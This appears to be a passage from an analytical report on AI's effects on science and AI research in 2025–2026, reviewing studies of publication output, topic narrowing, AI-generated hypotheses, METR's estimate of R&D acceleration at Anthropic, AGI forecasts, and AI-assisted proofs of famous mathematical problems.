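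To measure the range of topics, they converted each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers about similar things lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline and calculated for each sample

knowledge extent = distance from the average point to the farthest paper

Across 1,000 repetitions of the comparison, the median range of topics was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The paper's abstract says that AI "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study, but this figure does not measure a fall over time. AI papers can narrow science as a whole only by drawing researchers away from other topics. Since they make up less than 1% of papers over the period, that effect has probably been small so far.

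*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the topics of AI papers, though the papers might also look alike partly because their abstracts share terms such as "neural network". In most fields, the five most common topics account for about 20 percentage points more of the AI papers than of the rest. Papers that reported other methods were about as varied as papers that reported none, so sharing a method doesn't seem to be enough to produce the concentration. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, while a topic's popularity and funding priority had almost no connection with AI use.

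The 22% lower engagement figure measures citations between papers, not personal contact between scientists. Hao and colleagues took all the papers that cite a given work and calculated how many of the possible citations among them exist. If ten papers cite a study, there are 45 possible citations among the ten. Nine actual citations would give a score of 20%, and a score 22% lower would mean about seven. Hao and colleagues interpret the low scores as "lonely crowds" of researchers who gather around a popular result without building on one another's work. But the papers that cited an AI paper also covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those that cited a non-AI paper, and researchers on distant topics have less reason to cite one another. Some of the difference in engagement may therefore arise because AI papers are useful to a wider range of people.

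### Language models and the number of papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, dealt with selection better by comparing authors' output before and after they began using language models, with similar non-users as a control group. Lasting differences in talent or funding therefore cancel out. Their data cover 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and looked for the resulting word patterns in later abstracts. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first abstract that showed those patterns.

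| Archive | Main subjects | Rise in output after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 36.2% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% |

These gains are much smaller than the threefold difference in the *Nature* study, which compared different people and covered mostly older kinds of AI. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained most, between 43.0% and 89.3% depending on the archive, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This pattern suggests much of the benefit comes from easier writing in English. The estimates may be too high, because authors can first count as adopters only in a month when they post a paper, which is more likely during a productive period.

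Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing has become a misleading sign of quality. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. These comparisons are within each group, so they don't show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. But editors have lost a quick way to guess which papers deserve attention, just as submissions are increasing.

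The same study contains evidence that AI broadens what scientists read. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to those who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers. Adopters' reference lists shifted slightly toward such works too. These findings are compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, since scientists can read more widely and still work on the same data-rich problems as everyone else.

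### Hours saved and hypotheses left untested

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and catalogued 2,690 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), those who reported a net time saving gained just under seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research.

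These are people's own estimates, and Google sells some of the tools in question. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*), Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. He also reports that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

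In the survey, 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, within the past two years, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a year and normally thinks of 12. If AI helps it think of 24, the backlog grows by 14 a year instead of 2, but the laboratory still runs 10 tests. It will make more discoveries only if it picks better hypotheses from the longer list. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, so the survey does not show whether the longer lists contain better ones.

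The slow steps limit the overall gain, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Blekhman supposes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time. Making them 100 times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5%.

Most of the scientists surveyed said that AI gave them more access to insights from other disciplines and led to broader and more ambitious research agendas. But about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

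*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a similar study published by OpenAI of its own users, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research use of ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks sooner. If experiments are the bottleneck, finishing the other tasks sooner will speed up discovery much less than they expect.

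### Scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the quality of AI-generated hypotheses in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, all posted after 2023. From each one they extracted the scientific puzzle and its background, removed anything that gave away the authors' hypotheses, and had 26 language models propose their own. They asked the preprints' authors to rate five of these hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part, about one for every 18 preprints, and 5,259 gave usable answers.

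The models almost never generated "null" hypotheses, which propose that an expected effect is absent. People rarely propose them either, and they appeared in only 0.8% of the papers, but every model generated them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper's authors had proposed one, none of the models did. Giving the models more background or access to web search didn't close the gap. Bao and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible, since scientists publish positive findings far more often than negative ones. The papers' authors also had an advantage because they could draw on preliminary results that weren't available to any model.

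The 19 models that answer without extended reasoning tended to converge on similar hypotheses, while the seven reasoning models produced hypotheses about as varied as those of human authors. The reasoning models still proposed too few null hypotheses.

The survey can't show whether people or models have more novel ideas, because the scientists did not rate their own hypotheses. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared the two in a study with more than 100 researchers in language processing. Experts gave AI-generated ideas an average of 5.64 out of ten for novelty and human ideas 4.84. When Bao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate novelty, it gave AI hypotheses 7.30 out of nine and the scientists' own 6.20, but AI judges are less reliable on this question because their ratings agreed only weakly with those of the scientists.

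Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists' own preferences may explain how varied AI suggestions lead to a narrower literature. When deciding what to pursue, scientists in their study gave a hypothesis's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty, and they favoured hypotheses that resembled their own work. However, the scientists knew that AI had produced the hypotheses, and they reported only what they would be willing to do.

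These preferences are predictable enough for AI to help sort a backlog of hypotheses. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the ratings. It correctly predicted which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would consider more novel 69% of the time. By comparison, independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The model learned to predict scientists' preferences, but it did not learn which hypotheses turn out to be true.

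Bao and colleagues also studied 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT appeared. Rewording alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because having a language model polish 100,000 older abstracts didn't change the share. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove that AI caused the rise.

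### Whether AI could slow science

In *Could AI slow science?*, computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue that AI may not benefit science even if it benefits individual scientists. The number of papers has grown exponentially, but breakthroughs have not kept pace, which they call the "production-progress paradox". If progress isn't limited by a shortage of papers, helping scientists write more of them won't remove the limit. It could make matters worse by adding to overproduction and spreading errors from badly used software.

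The incentive they describe is real, since scientists who publish more tend to advance faster in their careers, whether or not their field progresses faster. There is also evidence of more errors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023.

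Castellacci and colleagues add that publication counts have risen with AI use while measures of novelty, disruption and breakthroughs have not. But the studies they cite for the lack of breakthroughs date from 2011 and 2020, and the one on disruption uses data that end in 2010. These studies describe science before language models, so they can't show how AI has affected it. So far, the evidence that AI speeds up writing more than discovery is stronger than the evidence that it slows discovery down. For AI to slow discovery, the extra papers would have to mislead researchers or use up something scarce, such as reviewers' time, by enough to outweigh the hours AI saves, and nobody has measured whether they do.

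The argument is weakest where AI provides something that scientists lacked. AlphaFold, for example, broadened research by giving scientists predicted structures for proteins they had barely studied. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then increased by 15% to 40%, relative to proteins whose structure was already known. Hill and Stein have so far found no matching increase in early drug development, which is consistent with a bottleneck further along. Mathematicians don't face that delay, since computers can check proofs, and AI has already solved open problems in their field.

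More capable AI might also change which questions scientists choose. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes well-understood subjects easier to work on, so scientists do more incremental research. Only sufficiently capable AI leads them towards more novel work. If Gans is right, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured could reverse as AI improves. But the models are theoretical, and in them a shift to novel work can slow growth by spreading knowledge more thinly.

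How much each study reveals about current AI depends on the systems it covered.

| Study | AI covered | What newer AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Mostly machine learning from before ChatGPT | The focus on data-rich topics, if AI helps to collect new data |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Language models up to June 2024, before reasoning models | The size of the gain in output |
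| Bao and colleagues | 26 general-purpose models, from about the generation of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini | The shortage of null hypotheses |
| Codreanu and colleagues | The tools scientists were using by 2026 | The time spent on checking |

Researchers have begun to test later models. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compares scientists with 25 versions of language models, including Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to predict which factors, alone or in pairs, would matter most in a new analysis that the models had not seen. Codreanu expects better models to reduce the work of checking results but not to eliminate it soon, because science establishes that a result is true partly through clinical trials and repeated experiments.

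## The record of AI development: speed and new capabilities

AI companies can find out whether an idea works sooner than most scientists can, because their experiments are mostly training runs and software tests and they use the results themselves. If automated research speeds up progress anywhere, it should do so at these companies first.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. Yet a safety report on the company's new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon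 scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

On 29 November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and credited it with a faster launch schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

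The two statements are compatible. As ideas get harder to find, keeping the index rising steadily takes more effort, and AI could have supplied much of the extra effort. It would then be a major factor in progress even though progress did not speed up. The index can't confirm this, because nobody knows how fast it would have risen without AI. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to more recent work than the October report covered. The release schedule is weak evidence either way. The four versions offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release several versions of one generation quickly without improving its best model any faster.

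### Programmers, surveys and lines of code

METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up individual workers. In its trials, a random draw decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. An update by METR (2026) from February gives these results:

| Programmers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
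| Members of that group who took part again | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits in the later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding up programmers by late 2025. The later figures may understate the benefit, because the programmers and tasks that AI helps most may be missing from the trial.

People's own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. The March 2025 figure comes from about the same time as the trial in which AI made programmers slower, though the two studies covered different people and the survey asked about the value of work rather than its speed. Still, METR had already found that programmers misjudge how much AI speeds them up, and its own staff, who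 knew this, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

Anthropic's programmers were producing about eight times as much code by the second quarter of 2026. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated what this would mean for research if coding had previously taken half of a researcher's time:

speed-up of research = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent on coding, and the formula assumes that AI does not help with anything else. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the answer falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

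The calculation counts each new line of code as worth as much as an old one. That may be wrong, because people write more code of doubtful value when code is easier to produce. A commenter on the note described the same thing happening with product ideas, where a team can test more than before but finds good ones about as often as it used to. Progress would then rise much less than the amount of code.

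### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has sped up a laboratory's progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their estimates compare the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

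| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

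The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks the internal models rule this out. The difference matters for forecasting because a steeper trend keeps adding to the gains after a one-time jump would have stopped. Epoch AI tests for acceleration similarly, by comparing a single straight line with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that bends once, and several curves that steepen continuously.

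METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, although other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. But AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment and was allowed to say that material had been redacted. Its conclusion therefore deserves more weight than a company's own announcement, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

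This finding and Google DeepMind's can both be true, because the two companies use different indexes and may have automated different amounts of their work. The pace of progress could also have doubled at one company and stayed the same at the other.

### How much faster the researchers became

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

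Progress comes partly from software and partly from growth in training compute. If software accounts for a share s of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before. That means three times as fast if software accounted for half of earlier progress, and 2.5 times if two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

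If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and each can partly replace the other, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of research labour. Making progress two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate, since Anthropic can't hire people any faster than before.

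Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. Cotra compares the speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to a team of ten, because ten people would not get ten times as much done. By these numbers, making researchers ten times faster has only doubled progress.

Kwa's lower figure leads to a much smaller effect. The square root of 2.8 is about 1.7, and if software accounts for half to two thirds of progress, making software progress 1.7 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. That is near the bottom of METR's range and close to its estimate for all developers. But Kwa counted only faster coding and used data from earlier in the year.

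This evidence doesn't show whether a shortage of compute will eventually stop the acceleration. Cotra's tenfold figure can't test this, because the square-root rule assumes there is no cap. The employees' estimate doesn't help much either, because a tenfold increase in labour speeds up research 2.4-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2-fold if there is no cap, and current measurements are far too rough to distinguish the two.

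### Current forecasts

METR's assessment surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026). Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

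Some leaders at Google DeepMind also expect rapid progress, despite the company's October finding. "'It's Soon'" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. Another founder, Shane Legg, provisionally estimates a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 ("Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", Digg, November 2026). Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch AI's 2024 work on the returns to software research, forecast a longer wait in a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel ("AI researchers debate what we should do next", November 2026).

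| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
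| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These forecasts concern different events, so the gap between them is smaller than the dates suggest. "Minimal AGI" could exist years before machines do every job. Erdil has argued since at least 2025 that AI research depends on compute for experiments as well as on thinking, and that automating the whole economy will require many abilities that AI companies haven't yet developed. The AI Futures Project would expect to see a doubling of progress at one company at this stage, but a doubling also fits Erdil's view, because a bottleneck that limits a large speed-up may hardly affect a small one.

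Patel (November 2026), in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. That inference depends on how similar the two kinds of work are, and one difference is that AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works.

### Falling costs

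The clearest speed gain in the record is the falling cost of doing the same task. "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

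Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 60% of the cost per task, but only because Google had halved its prices for the launch. At the normal price, Argon would cost about 1.2 times as much as Astra. Argon also generated more than twice as many tokens per task as Astra. Artificial Analysis' later "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task.

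Reaching the same test score at a lower cost is not evidence of a new ability, but lower costs can make harder problems affordable to solve. If a model needs 1,000 attempts to find a proof, and the cost of each attempt falls 13-fold a year, then in about two years and eight months all 1,000 attempts will cost what one costs today.

### Mathematical results

Mathematics offers the strongest evidence that AI systems can do things their predecessors could not. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult math problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version 14 months later. Epoch AI then declared the test saturated.

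GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Other systems had already solved each of the rest at least once, so part of the final rise in scores came from one model reliably solving problems that several had solved occasionally. The 2025 score does not measure how many of the problems models could then have solved with thousands of attempts. Tier 4 is therefore good evidence of a large improvement within practical limits of time and money, but it can't show how much of that improvement extra attempts alone would have produced.

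Harder evidence came from problems mathematicians had failed to solve. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859 when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) explains that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). The proof also establishes a more general statement about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

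Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) quotes him saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was a collaboration, so it doesn't show that Claude would have chosen a successful approach without him.

The length of the proof is a poor guide to its ideas. By 25 November there was a version with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, so most of the original's length was unnecessary to the argument. Michael Rubinstein checked the shorter version in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). A computer check establishes that every step is valid, but not whether the proof introduces new concepts or combines known ones in a new way. It also doesn't record the failed attempts or the computing power used in the search.

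Claude seems to have had less help with the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator turns each vector in a space into another, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. Apart from trivial cases, every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space has one. The problem asks whether, with the same exception, every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed one.

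On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The general strategy had been used before. By the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators without invariant subspaces in other kinds of infinite-dimensional space, but nobody had managed it in a Hilbert space until Claude found a construction that worked there. The proof is only five pages long, which suggests that finding the argument was harder than writing it down. But a short proof can follow a very long search, and a company may put a great deal of computation into a single question.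 For example, roughly 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Both results are qualitative gains for AI if earlier systems could not, in practice, have found them. That seems very likely, given how poorly mid-2025 models did on Tier 4. The source of the new ability is much less clear.

### Causes that changed together

Between 2025 and 2026, AI companies trained models with more compute, improved the data and algorithms, and gave the models more time and more agents for each problem. They made these changes at the same time, so the final scores don't separate their effects. For example, Argon scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than a model released more than seven months earlier, the last Gemini above Google's cheaper Flash class. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend performance on DeepMind's own index to more computing power and organisational investment,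 and Argon also generates many tokens for each task.

To measure how much of the improvement on Tier 4 came from thinking time, someone would have to give a July 2025 model the same budget per problem as GPT-6 Astra. If the old model then scored 60%, extra time would explain much of the improvement, whereas a score of 6% would mean that nearly all of it came from changes to the model. The published scores are for the old model with its old budget and the new model with its new one, so they are consistent with either result. Experiments on single models show that extra time helps greatly on some tasks and barely at all on others, so they can't be used to estimate its effect on Tier 4.

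Even a fair comparison would leave out that speed may have helped produce the better model. Faster chips let a company complete a larger training run in the same number of months, and researchers who work faster with AI can try more algorithms before the next release. This counts against the claim that faster research and training never lead to new abilities, but we can infer little from it about what a model with fixed weights gains by running faster.

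### Solving problems and understanding them

In September 2026, before either of the Anthropic results, 25 Fields Medal winners criticised the use of famous problems as a benchmark. In "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (Terence Tao and colleagues), they accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics, and that companies' race to solve them harms the subject.

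The proxy worked well when people solved the problems, because a mathematician who settled a hard question usually developed ideas that others could learn and reuse. Computer proofs weaken the connection between solving a problem and producing such ideas. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and might still not know why it works. The 76,000-line version would take less than three days at that pace, and the paper on invariant subspaces is short enough to teach in a seminar. Tao and colleagues' objection therefore applies more strongly to some AI proofs than to others. It is also not an objection to AI's ability to solve problems, which they accept.

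Hassabis has proposed a test that comes closer to measuring conceptual originality. An AI system would learn only what people knew in 1911 and then try to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The system would have to work out what kind of theory was needed, whereas the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem were already precise questions when AI took them up.

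Passing the test would still involve combining known ideas. By 1911, Einstein had already proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces that he later used. The system would need to connect the two. Its trainers would have far less text than today's developers do, so a failure might be due to a lack of data. They would also have to keep later knowledge out of the training data and the questions.

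Even if a system derived general relativity from what was known in 1911, speed might explain its success. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and general relativity accounts for the difference. A fast enough system could generate huge numbers of candidate theories and keep those that gave the right orbit. The number of theories it tried would therefore be as informative as whether it found the right one.
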